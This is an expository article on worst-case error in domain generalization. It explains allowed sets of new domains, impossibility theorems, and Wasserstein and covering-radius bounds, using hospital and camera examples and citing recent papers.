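# Worst-case error on unseen domains and the assumptions that bound it

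## What worst-case error on a new domain means

Domain generalization is the problem of training a predictor on data from several sources, such as hospitals, cameras, countries or years, so that it also works on a source that supplied no training data. A predictor that does well on all the training sources can still do badly on a new one, and how badly depends on what the new source may look like. In a worst-case analysis, one fixes the set of possible new sources, then finds the largest error the predictor can make on any of them.

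*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) starts with several large research hospitals that merge their patient records and train a model to predict a diagnosis from lab results and vital signs. A rural clinic that contributed no records then uses the model. The paper gives the usual reasons this can cause trouble, which are that facilities collect specimens by different methods and with different batches of chemicals, and that their populations differ in diet, environmental exposure and genes.

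Accuracy can drop a lot on a new domain. Camelyon17 is a public benchmark of small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network from scratch on patches from three of the hospitals. It classified 96.6% of fresh patches from those three correctly, but 78.7% at a fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth. The size of the drop also depends on the particular classifier, because accuracy on an unseen hospital can vary between training runs. The benchmark's original baseline reached 70.3% at the fifth hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs that differed only in their random seed.

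### Domains, risk and pooled training

A *domain* is a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. For a hospital, it gives the probability of every combination of patient record and true diagnosis. Two hospitals can differ in which patients they see, how common the disease is, or how likely a patient with a given lab value is to have it. A *source domain* is one with training data. The *new domain*, called the "target" in the literature, is the one where the classifier runs, and the classifier is not trained on any data from it.

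The *risk* of a predictor $f$ on a domain $Q$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

where $\ell$ scores the prediction $f(x)$ against the true label $y$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of a mistake, and its name is *error*.

Risk differs from the ranking scores that medical papers tend to report. The most common of these is AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. AUROC can fall when a model is used at a new hospital. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) tested Stanford-trained models of antibiotic resistance at three other hospital systems, and in the largest drop shown, AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.738. But AUROC can also stay high while decisions fail. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph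 classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a chest X-ray network still ranked edema cases at a new hospital with an AUROC above 0.82, yet at the decision threshold tuned on the old data, the share of edema cases it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

*Pooled training* means merging the data of all source domains and minimizing the average loss. The literature calls it empirical risk minimization, or ERM. If source domain $P_i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the records, the merged data follow the mixture $\bar P = \sum_i w_i P_i$, and

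$$R_{\bar P}(f) = \sum_i w_i R_{P_i}(f).$$

A hospital with 2% of the records has 2% of the influence on this sum, however badly the classifier does there.

### The allowed set

The *allowed set* $U$ is the set of domains the new domain may come from. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, call it the robustness set, and "uncertainty set" is also common. The *worst-case risk* of a fixed predictor is

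$$\sup_{Q\in U} R_Q(f),$$

the smallest number that its risk exceeds on no domain in $U$. The *worst-case gap* is this number minus $R_{\bar P}(f)$, the risk on the pooled source data.

The predictor is fixed before the worst domain in $U$ is chosen, so $U$ may well contain a domain on which this predictor does terribly and others do fine. Enlarging $U$ can raise the worst-case risk but never lower it. If $U$ contains the source domains, the gap is never negative, because the pooled risk is a weighted average of the source risks and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

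Testing at a held-out hospital gives an estimate of a lower bound on the worst case. The network that Vadlamani and colleagues trained has an error of about 0.327 at the fifth hospital and 0.034 at the training hospitals, so its worst-case gap is at least about 0.29 for every $U$ that includes the fifth hospital. Testing at more hospitals could raise that figure, but an upper bound has to come from a description of $U$.

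The bound therefore depends mostly on the assumption about $U$. Kostin and colleagues sort much of the earlier literature by this assumption. Some authors allow every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution, some allow mixtures of the source domains, and some allow any change that preserves certain causal relations. Other assumptions cap how much more likely any data point may become, limit the size of a linear shift, or admit only known transformations of the source data. $U$ must be wide enough to include the hospital where the classifier is eventually used, but narrow enough to give a useful bound. Each case below is a choice of $U$, including those where the domain is picked at random or by an adversary.

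### Average, most, or all

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) gives three versions of what "works on new domains" can mean. Two of them need a *meta-distribution* $M$, a probability distribution from which whole domains are drawn.

The weakest guarantee is a low average error across domains, $\mathbb{E}_{Q\sim M}[R_Q(f)]$, which still allows high error on some of them. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out that an average error of 0.25 can come from zero error on three quarters of the domains and error 1, with every label wrong, on the remaining quarter. By Markov's inequality, if the average error is $m$, at most a share $m/\tau$ of the domains can have error $\tau$ or more. An average of 0.01 therefore limits the domains with error 0.5 or more to 2% of the total, while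 an average of 0.25 limits them only to half.

A stricter goal is low risk on all but a small fraction $\gamma$ of domains:

$$\Pr_{Q\sim M}[R_Q(f)\le\tau]\ \ge\ 1-\gamma.$$

With $\gamma = 0.05$, the error may still be arbitrarily high at one new hospital in twenty. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the worst-case goal, except that it ignores domains of probability zero.

The strictest goal is low risk on every allowed domain, $\sup_{Q\in U}R_Q(f)\le\tau$. It needs no meta-distribution, only the set.

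Researchers disagree about whether to target worst-case error. Eastwood and colleagues argue that worst-case training makes predictors over-cautious because it guards against unlikely domains, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument. In *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object that nobody has a satisfactory mathematical construction of a probability distribution over all possible domains, and they bound the risk on any domain in a given set instead. In practice, a company that sells a classifier to hundreds of clinics can reason about the fraction of clinics where it fails, but that fraction is of little use to a single clinic deciding whether to buy it, unless the clinic has some reason to think of itself as a random draw.

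### Two classifiers that pooling ranks the wrong way round

Dwork, Hu and Shao give a toy example in which the best classifier depends on the goal. There are only two candidate classifiers (called hypotheses in learning theory). The steady classifier errs on 30% of cases in every domain. The uneven classifier makes no mistakes on half of the domains and errs on 50% of cases in the rest.

| | Error on half of the domains | Error on the other half | Average error | Worst-case error | Worst-case gap |
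|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Uneven classifier | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Suppose ten hospitals, five of each kind, contribute 1,000 records each. On the merged data, the steady classifier makes 3,000 mistakes and the uneven one makes 2,500. Pooled training therefore picks the uneven classifier, even though it does no better than chance at five of the ten hospitals.

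The same thing can happen when hospitals supply different numbers of records. If the hospitals where the uneven classifier fails supply a share $w$ of the records, its pooled error is $0.5w$, which is below 0.3 whenever $w$ is under 0.6. Choosing by pooled error can therefore select this classifier even when most of the records come from hospitals where it is wrong half the time.

If the goal is low risk on most domains, the choice of classifier depends on the error limit and the share of domains that must meet it. Someone who wants error of at most 0.3 at 95% of hospitals has to choose the steady classifier, while someone content with half of the hospitals would choose the uneven one, which has zero error at that half.

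The obvious fix is to choose the classifier whose largest error over the source domains is smallest. Dwork, Hu and Shao analyse this rule, which they call min-max ERM. Here it selects the steady classifier, provided at least one source hospital is of the kind where the uneven classifier fails. With three source hospitals, each equally likely to be of either kind, there is a one in eight chance that none is of that kind. The uneven classifier then makes no errors on the available data, and min-max ERM selects it, as pooling does.

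Training to improve performance on the worst-off source domain does not always help on real data. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues compared one such method, GroupDRO, with pooled training. At one hospital system, the median AUROC was 0.711 with GroupDRO and 0.720 with pooling. That system had contributed training data, so the comparison provides little evidence about performance at a new hospital.

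### What "unbounded" means for a classifier

Whether the worst case can grow without limit depends on the loss. Squared loss, the usual choice for predicting a quantity, has no upper bound. Suppose the true value is $x$ and a model predicts $1.1x$. At $x = 10$ the prediction is off by 1 and the loss is 1; at $x = 100$ the loss is 100; at $x = 1{,}000$ it is 10,000. If $U$ places no limit on the size of the inputs, this slightly wrong model's worst-case risk is infinite.

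Classification error never exceeds 1, so calling the worst-case error of a two-label problem "unbounded" means that no guarantee better than guessing is possible. A coin toss has error exactly 0.5 on every domain, because it matches the true label half of the time whatever that label is. A guarantee of 0.5 or more is therefore useless, since guessing achieves 0.5 without data or training. With $m$ labels, uniform guessing has error $1 - 1/m$, so a useful guarantee must be below that.

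Guessing is a low bar only if we assume something about $U$. Where 2% of patients have a disease, labelling everyone healthy gives an error of 0.02, but the error stays that low in a new domain only if the disease is also rare there.

### VC dimension and the part of the error that more data removes

Even on the source domains, we can only estimate a classifier's true risk from its average loss on a finite sample. How far the estimate can be from the true risk depends on how flexible the class of candidate classifiers is. The standard measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

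Suppose each patient record is a single lab value, and the candidates are all rules of the form "ill if the value is above $a$". For a patient with value 5, the cutoff $a = 4$ gives the label ill and $a = 6$ gives healthy, so the class can produce both labels. Now add a patient with value 8. A cutoff of 4 labels both patients ill, 6 labels only the second ill, and 9 labels neither ill. No cutoff labels the first patient ill and the second healthy. Every other pair also has a labeling that no cutoff can produce, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "ill if the value lies between $a$ and $b$" can label two patients in all four ways. They can't label three patients in all eight ways, because no interval contains the two outer values without the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

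For a class of VC dimension $d$, Dwork, Hu and Shao cite the standard result: a number of records of order

$$\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

from each of $k$ source domains is enough to estimate the error of every classifier in the class to within $\varepsilon$ on all $k$ domains at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $d = 10$, five hospitals, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 5,800 records per hospital, times a constant. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number.

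All of this concerns the source domains. Write $\hat R(f)$ for the average loss on the pooled training sample. The risk on a new domain $Q$ then splits into three parts:

$$R_Q(f) = \hat R(f) + \big[R_{\bar P}(f)-\hat R(f)\big] + \big[R_Q(f)-R_{\bar P}(f)\big].$$

At the fifth hospital, the three parts for Vadlamani and colleagues' tumour network are roughly 0.032, 0.002 and 0.293. The 0.002 may be slightly too small, because they also used the fresh patches to choose which version of the network to keep. A low VC dimension and a large sample keep the second part small but don't limit the third, which depends on how far $Q$ may differ from the hospitals that supplied the data.

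## No restriction on the new domain

If we assume nothing about the new domain, the allowed set $U$ contains every probability distribution over inputs and labels. No classifier for a two-label problem can then guarantee an error below 1/2.

### An input that no source contains

The *support* of a domain is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur in it. Suppose five hospitals that treat only adults supply the training data, and the new domain is a children's hospital. Take one child's record $x^*$, which lies outside the support of all five sources, and consider two possible new domains, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$. Every patient in both has the record $x^*$, but the label is always 0 (healthy) in $Q_0$ and always 1 (ill) in $Q_1$.

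Let $p$ be the probability that the trained classifier labels $x^*$ as ill, counting the randomness in the training sample, in the training procedure and in the classifier itself. The training data come from the five adult hospitals whichever new domain we face, so $p$ is the same for both. The expected errors are

$$R_{Q_0} = p, \qquad R_{Q_1} = 1-p.$$

The classifier's error rates in the two domains add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, which is no better than tossing a coin. A deterministic classifier, once trained, always gives $x^*$ the same label, so it is wrong about every patient in one of the two domains. With $m$ labels, there is at least one label that the classifier outputs with probability at most $1/m$, so its error is at least $1-1/m$ in the domain where that label is the true one.

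This argument does not depend on the number of hospitals, the number of records or the type of model. It also applies when only a share $q$ of the new domain's patients have records outside the support. The worst-case error is then at least $q$ for a deterministic classifier and at least $q/2$ for one that guesses. For example, at a hospital where 20% of patients are children, no deterministic classifier trained on adults can guarantee an error below 0.2.

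*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, includes a proposition of this kind, called "support mismatch impossibility". It comes up there because some methods train a network to represent inputs from two domains so that they are hard to tell apart. Such a method can make children's records look like adults' records, but it doesn't supply the missing diagnoses.

A new domain can contain unfamiliar inputs, and it can also change the labels of familiar ones. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie et al., 2021) describes images of the digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds. In every source domain, images with label 0 have a red background and images with label 1 have a blue one. In every other domain, the colours are reversed. The training data fit two tasks equally well, distinguishing the digits and distinguishing the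 colours, and a classifier that learned the colours gets every image from the other domains wrong.

More sources don't help if they all resemble each other. Dwork and colleagues point out that even a large set of identical hospitals gives little reason to expect success at a very different one. They therefore ask the learner to compete with the worst classifier that still fits the sources, rather than meet a fixed error limit.

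### A regression example

A new domain can also do damage with inputs that look ordinary. Suppose $Y$ is the severity of a disease, $X_1$ is a risk factor, and $X_2$ is a lab reading that measures severity with some noise:

$$X_1\sim N(0,1),\qquad Y = X_1+e,\qquad X_2 = Y+v+d.$$

The noise terms $e$ and $v$ are standard normal and independent of each other and of $X_1$. The number $d$ is the calibration offset of the hospital's lab machine. All the source hospitals have well-calibrated machines, so $d=0$ in every source.

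A linear predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ misses $Y$ in the source data by

$$Y-aX_1-bX_2 = (1-a-b)X_1+(1-b)e-bv,$$

so its risk under squared loss is $(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2+b^2$. Choosing $a=1-b$ removes the first term, and the other two are smallest together at $b=1/2$. With plenty of data, pooled least squares therefore predicts $(X_1+X_2)/2$, with risk 1/2. Predicting $X_1$ alone leaves the whole of $e$ unexplained and has risk 1.

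At a new hospital with offset $d$, the pooled predictor misses by $(e-v-d)/2$, and its risk is

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac{d^2}{4} = \tfrac12+\tfrac{d^2}{4}.$$

| Offset $d$ | Risk of $(X_1+X_2)/2$ | Risk of $X_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 1 |

The two predictors tie at $d^2=2$, an offset of about 1.41 in either direction. The lab reading has a standard deviation of 1.73 in the sources, so an offset of about 0.8 standard deviations is enough to cancel everything that the reading contributed. Any predictor that gives $X_2$ a weight $b$ other than zero has a term $b^2d^2$ in its risk. If $d$ has no limit, the worst-case risk of every such predictor is infinite. (If $|d|$ has a known cap, a small positive weight on $X_2$ does best.)

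Nothing in the source data marks $X_1$ as the safe feature. Judged alone, $X_2$ even looks better, because predicting $2X_2/3$ has a source risk of 2/3 against 1 for $X_1$. And exactly the same source distribution arises if the dependence runs in the opposite direction:

$$X_2\sim N(0,3),\qquad Y=\tfrac23X_2+e',\qquad X_1=\tfrac12Y+v'+c,$$

with independent noise terms $e'$ of variance 2/3 and $v'$ of variance 1/2, and with $c=0$ in every source. If new domains differ in $c$, then $2X_2/3$ has risk 2/3 everywhere, while $X_1$ alone has risk $1+c^2$, or 101 at $c=10$. Someone who sees only source data can't tell which of the two situations holds. The only linear predictors whose risk stays bounded in both are constants, and the best constant, 0, has risk 2.

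*Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) uses a similar pair of problems, with identical source distributions and different target classifiers, to calculate how much source data can be worth. In its model, the source and target classifiers differ by a tilt of unknown direction and size at most about $\tau$. With $m$ source records of signal strength $s$ and $n$ labelled records from the new domain, the best achievable guarantee scales as $1/(n+I_S)$, where

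$$\frac{1}{I_S} = \frac{1}{ms^2}+\frac{\tau^2}{s^2}.$$

The source data are thus worth about $I_S$ labelled records from the new domain. With $s=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, 100 source records are worth 50 from the new domain, 10,000 are worth 99, and no number is worth more than 100.

### The same example with two labels

Now let the label be 1 if $Y>0$ and 0 otherwise, so half the patients have each label. The pooled prediction $(X_1+X_2)/2$ is the expected value of $Y$ given both features, and in the sources the best classifier labels a patient 1 whenever this prediction is positive.

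Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $\rho$ have different signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. The pooled prediction has correlation $\sqrt3/2$ with $Y$, so its error is 1/6. $X_1$ has correlation $1/\sqrt2$ with $Y$, so the classifier that uses only the sign of $X_1$ has an error of 1/4.

A calibration offset raises the pooled prediction by $d/2$ for every patient. The pooled classifier's error rises from 0.17 at $d=0$ to 0.30 at $d=2$ and 0.45 at $d=4$. For very large $d$ it labels every patient 1, which is right for half of them, so its error tends to 1/2. The error of the classifier based on $X_1$ is 1/4 for every $d$.

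The error can go past 1/2 if the relation between the lab reading and the disease reverses. Suppose the new domain has $X_2=-kY+v$ with $k>0$, so that sicker patients have lower readings. The correlation between $Y$ and the pooled prediction becomes

$$\rho = \frac{1-2k}{2\sqrt{1-k+k^2}}.$$

At $k=1$ this is $-1/2$ and the error is 2/3. $X_1$ still pulls the prediction in the right direction, which keeps the error from being higher. At $k=10$ the reading outweighs $X_1$ and the error is 0.97, and as $k$ grows further the error tends to 1. The classifier fails as it did with the coloured digits, except that here it also had a reliable feature and gave it too little weight.

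### With unlabelled data from the new domain

In *domain adaptation*, a neighbouring problem, the learner has labelled data from a source and also unlabelled data from the new domain. The children's hospital, for example, sends its records without diagnoses. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions make this enough. They studied three:

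- *Similar inputs*: the distributions of the unlabelled inputs in the two domains are close.
- *A shared good classifier*: some classifier in the class under consideration has low error on both domains.
- *Covariate shift*: the inputs may be distributed differently, but the probability of each label given the input is the same in both domains.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) proves that covariate shift and a classifier that does well on both domains are not enough to guarantee successful learning. Neither are covariate shift and similar inputs in the two domains. Both results hold for every algorithm that has no labelled data from the new domain. They therefore also apply to domain generalization, where the learner doesn't even have unlabelled data from that domain.

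The children's hospital example shows why having a classifier that is good on both domains isn't enough. Suppose the class contains two classifiers that are both perfect on adults but disagree about $x^*$. Whichever is right about $x^*$ has zero error on both domains, and covariate shift holds because adults and children have no records in common. An unlabelled copy of $x^*$ doesn't help the learner choose between the two classifiers, because it shows only that such a child exists.

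Another toy case shows that a classifier can fail on a new domain even when the inputs are similar to those of the source. Let the source inputs be the even numbers from 2 to 100, all with label 0, and let the new inputs be the odd numbers from 1 to 99. The available classifiers are cutoffs, which label a number 1 if it lies above some value. The share of even numbers between any two cutoffs differs from the share of odd numbers by at most 0.02, so the inputs are very similar by the standard of these classifiers. But the odd numbers could all have label 1. Covariate shift would still hold, since no number occurs in both domains, yet a cutoff with zero error on the source must lie at 100 or above and would be wrong on every odd number. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the corresponding theorem, which states that the learner's error can exceed 1/2 with high probability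 even with covariate shift and a small divergence between the inputs.

Covariate shift is no condition at all if the two domains don't overlap, which is why Ben David and colleagues call it "rather weak". Researchers often assume it because it sounds strong. Ben David and colleagues also warn against the popular remedy of giving more weight to source records that resemble the new domain's inputs. This reweighting can greatly improve the result on one problem and badly damage it on another, even when the two problems look identical in the data available for training.

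The 2010 theorems leave open the case where the domains have similar inputs and share a good classifier. For this case, *From Approximation to Emergence* presents a positive result that the error on the new domain is at most the sum of the source error, a discrepancy between the domains, and the error of the best shared classifier. In the example with even and odd numbers, the last term is large because every cutoff's errors on the two domains add up to at least 1.

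*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, adds the strong assumption that some classifier in a small class labels the new domain perfectly. Even then, the total number of records needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The paper also shows that in some settings most of these records can be unlabelled ones from the new domain, which are easier to obtain.

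Bounds of this type are uninformative without a restriction on the new domain. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, bounds the excess loss of pooled training over each domain's own best classifier, averaged over the new domains. Two terms in the bound shrink as the sources supply more records. Another term depends on how far the new domains are from the sources, and Zheng notes that training can't reduce it. For a loss between 0 and 1, this term is $2\sqrt2$ times an average of Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. A new domain that shares no inputs with the sources makes the term at least 2.35, although the excess loss can't exceed 1. Zheng still concludes that pooled training performs well on unseen domains given enough domains and records, but the bound supports this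 only if the distances are small.

An empty bound doesn't prove that a classifier will fail. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) observes that the discrepancy term can be at its maximum even when generalization is intuitively easy. The impossibility results rule out a guarantee that covers every new domain, but a particular classifier may still do well at a particular hospital.

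### When pooled training is nearly optimal

*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives lower and upper bounds on the error in new domains. It finds that, under some conditions, pooled training has an error rate within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, and the learner doesn't need to know or estimate how far the new domain is from the sources. The paper offers this as an explanation for why specialized algorithms fail to beat carefully tuned pooled training on DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks. The same analysis also yields a no-free-lunch theorem, the usual name for a proof that no algorithm does well on every problem.

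These findings are compatible with the 2010 theorems because "optimal" describes how a learning algorithm compares with others and does not limit its error. If $U$ contains every domain, the best possible guarantee is an error of 1/2, so an algorithm can match it and still be useless. Pooling also cannot be nearly optimal for every choice of $U$. In the regression example with unlimited offsets in $X_2$, the pooled predictor has infinite worst-case risk, while a predictor that uses only $X_1$ has a risk of 1.

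*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) gives lower bounds on the worst-case excess risk in several settings, including covariate shift and a case where any two domains are within a limited distance of each other. The bounds show that no algorithm can significantly outperform pooled training in any of the settings the paper considers.

The most explicit conditions come from Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, also at ICML. They study a learner with data from many sources and possibly some from the new domain. Write $\mathcal{E}_Q(h)$ for the excess error of a classifier $h$ on a domain $Q$, meaning its error minus that of the best classifier in the class. Their conditions are:

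1. One classifier $h^*$ is the best in the class on every source and on the new domain.
2. Each source $P$ has a *transfer exponent* $\rho$ to the new domain $Q$, so that $\mathcal{E}_Q(h)\le C_\rho\,\mathcal{E}_P(h)^{1/\rho}$ for every $h$ in the class, with $C_\rho\ge2$.
3. In every domain, the probability that $h$ and $h^*$ disagree is at most $C_\beta\,\mathcal{E}(h)^\beta$, where $\mathcal{E}(h)$ is the excess error in that domain, $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and $C_\beta\ge2$.

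The bound restricts the new domain through the transfer exponent $\rho$. With $C_\rho=2$ and $\rho=2$, an excess error of 0.0001 on the source guarantees an excess error of at most 0.02 on the new domain. For the adult hospitals and the child's record $x^*$, no finite exponent works, because a classifier can have zero excess error on adults and a large excess error on children. The exponent is then infinite and the bound is $C_\rho$, which is at least 2. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, this bound doesn't limit it.

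If the learner knows how the sources rank by exponent, it can use the best ones and leave out the rest. Order the sources from the smallest exponent to the largest, and let $\bar\rho_t$ be the average exponent of the first $t$, weighted by their numbers of records. Up to constants, the best achievable guarantee on the excess error is

$$\min_t\,\big(n_{(1)}+\dots+n_{(t)}\big)^{-1/((2-\beta)\bar\rho_t)},$$

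where $n_{(s)}$ is the number of records from the source in place $s$. Take $\beta=0$ and two sources with 10,000 records each, one with exponent 1 and the other with exponent 3. Using only the source with exponent 1 gives $10{,}000^{-1/2}=0.01$. Using both gives an average exponent of 2 and a rate of $20{,}000^{-1/4}$, or about 0.084, so the learner should ignore half of its data.

A learner that doesn't know the ranking can't always achieve this. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved this in 2022, but only for sources with fewer than $2/\beta-1$ records each, which means at most two records when $\beta=1/2$. Hanneke and Xu prove it for any number of records per source. They take this to mean that abundant data per source can't overcome the difficulty. But their proof requires the number of sources to grow exponentially with the number of records in each. For 100 records per source, $e^{100}$ is more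 than $10^{43}$, so the theorem has little bearing on a few dozen hospitals with thousands of records each.

The exception is $\beta=1$, where a learner can reach the best rate without knowing the ranking. For example, Hanneke and Xu's simplest setting has two classifiers that disagree only on one input, $x_1$, so the learner only has to find the right label for $x_1$. If $\beta=1$ and $C_\beta=2$, condition 3 requires every source containing $x_1$ to label it correctly at least 75% of the time. Pooled training amounts to a majority vote over the merged records, which then finds the right label. If $\beta=1/2$, a source in which $x_1$ makes up 1% of the inputs may label it correctly only 50.125% of the time. When such sources greatly outnumber the good ones, their near-random labels can outweigh the good sources' labels in the vote.

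## New domains close to a source domain

If every allowed domain is close to one that supplied training data, and the loss changes gradually from one data point to the next, a predictor can't do much worse on a new domain than on the nearest source domain. How much worse it can do depends on how "close" is defined.

### From a smooth loss to a bound on risk

Write $z=(x,y)$ for a data point and $\ell_f(z)$ for the loss of predictor $f$ on it. The loss is *$L$-Lipschitz* if it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

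$$|\ell_f(z)-\ell_f(z')|\le L\,d(z,z').$$

To compare two domains $P$ and $Q$, pair their data points. A *transport plan* $\pi$ is a joint distribution of pairs $(z,z')$ in which $z$ follows $P$ and $z'$ follows $Q$. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance within pairs under the cheapest plan:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[d(z,z')].$$

Every plan gives the same difference in risk, so

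$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell_f(z')-\ell_f(z)]\le L\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(z,z')].$$

Choosing the cheapest plan yields $R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+L\,W(P,Q)$.

The same bound follows from a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, which describes the distance from the other side:

$$W(P,Q)=\sup_{g\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[g]-\mathbb{E}_P[g]\big).$$

Dividing the loss by $L$ gives one such function $g$. The theorem is called a duality theorem because it turns a minimum into a maximum. It also shows that no better bound holds for all Lipschitz losses, since we can choose $g$ so that the difference between its means under $P$ and $Q$ is as close to $W(P,Q)$ as we like.

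Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, apply this to a predictor $\hat f$ that minimizes the average loss on $n$ records from a source $P$. Let $J_P$ and $J_Q$ be the lowest risks that any available predictor achieves on $P$ and on $Q$. With high probability,

$$R_Q(\hat f)-J_Q\le L\,W(P,Q)+(J_P-J_Q)+s_n,$$

where the sampling error $s_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The middle term, which they call the environment gap, is there only because the left side compares $\hat f$ with the best predictor for $Q$. Adding $J_Q$ to both sides removes it, and the risk on $Q$ is then at most $J_P+L\,W(P,Q)+s_n$.

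They also give an example in which the distance term is exact. The loss is $|1-xz|$, where the learner chooses $x$ between 0 and 1. The data value $z$ is always 1 in the source domain and always $a$ in the new one. Training gives $x=1$, which has no loss in the source domain and a loss of $|1-a|$ in the new one, exactly the distance between the two domains. At $a=3$ the loss is 2, although $x=1/3$ would have given zero loss there.

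Training can take the distance into account. *Distributionally robust optimization* minimizes the largest risk over all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance $r$ of the training data. Li and colleagues prove a bound for it that counts only the distance beyond $r$ but adds a penalty that grows with $r$. In their example, for $r<1$ the method still gives $x=1$, and its bound is never below the one for ordinary training. *Robust satisficing* allows a fixed amount of extra training loss so that the loss grows more slowly with distance. Allowing 0.6 gives $x=0.4$, which has a loss of 0.6 in the source but only 0.2 at $a=3$.

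### Covering the allowed set

With several sources, each new domain can use the nearest one. The *covering radius* is the distance from the sources to the farthest allowed domain:

$$r=\sup_{Q\in U}\min_i W(Q,P_i).$$

The worst-case risk then satisfies

$$\sup_{Q\in U}R_Q(f)\le\max_i R_{P_i}(f)+L\,r.$$

Pooled training keeps the average source risk low, but this bound takes the largest source risk and adds a term for distance. If source $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the records and the loss is never negative, a given pooled risk guarantees only that $R_{P_i}(f)\le R_{\bar P}(f)/w_i$. For example, a pooled error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 0.5 at a hospital that supplied 2% of the records.

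For example, suppose each domain is a camera angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and turning the camera by one degree changes a classifier's risk by at most 1 percentage point. Seven source domains are spaced 15 degrees apart, from 0 to 90. Every angle is then within 7.5 degrees of a source, so its risk is at most 7.5 points above the risk at the nearest source. If all seven source risks are equal, the worst-case gap is also at most 7.5 points. If they differ, the gap can be larger by up to the difference between the highest source risk and the pooled risk.

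Using both neighbours lowers the bound slightly. If the risk is 4% at 30 degrees and 6% at 45, then the risk at $30+t$ degrees is at most the smaller of $4+t$ and $6+(15-t)$ percent. This bound peaks at 12.5%, whereas adding 7.5 points to the larger risk gives 13.5%.

Suppose camera tilt and light direction also vary, each from 0 to 90 degrees and each with the same effect on risk. A grid of source domains must then include one for every combination of values.

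| Spacing | Sources, one parameter | Largest rise in risk, one parameter | Sources, three parameters | Largest rise, three parameters, if effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 4 | 15 points | 64 | 45 points |
| 15° | 7 | 7.5 points | 343 | 22.5 points |
| 5° | 19 | 2.5 points | 6,859 | 7.5 points |

The 343 sources limit the rise to 7.5 points only if the risk depends on the largest of the three differences. If the effects add up, the rise can reach 22.5 points with the same grid, and limiting it to 7.5 requires a grid of 6,859 sources. The smallest number of sources that achieves a given radius is called a *covering number*, which also appears in results on randomly drawn domains.

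The bound fails when the new domain lies outside the range the sources were meant to cover. A camera at 120 degrees is 30 degrees from the nearest source, so its risk could be 30 points higher. We can measure a camera's angle, but hospitals differ in many ways that nobody has listed, and no test on the source data shows how far the next hospital is from the sources.

### When the loss jumps

The 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, is not Lipschitz. Suppose every patient at the source hospital is ill and has a lab value of 5.01, and the classifier labels values above 5 as ill. At a new hospital, the machine reads 0.02 lower, so the same patients have a value of 4.99 and are all misclassified. The Wasserstein distance is 0.02, but the error goes from 0 to 1. If the source values are closer to the cutoff, an arbitrarily small shift can cause the same jump in error, so no finite $L$ works.

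The usual fix is the *ramp loss*, which also penalizes correct answers near the cutoff. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and the loss on a correct answer falls linearly from 1 at the cutoff to 0 at a distance $\gamma$ from it. The ramp loss is never below the 0–1 loss, and its slope is at most $1/\gamma$. If each patient keeps the same label under the shift, the error on $Q$ is at most the ramp risk on $P$ plus $W(P,Q)/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and a distance of 0.1, the added term is 0.2. For the patients at 5.01, the ramp risk at the source is already 0.98, so the bound is uninformative.

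For a neural network, the distance to the cutoff is a difference in the network's score. If the score can change by up to $L_h$ per unit of input, the slope becomes $L_h/\gamma$. When small changes in an image can change the score a lot, $L_h$ is large and the bound exceeds 1 at very short distances.

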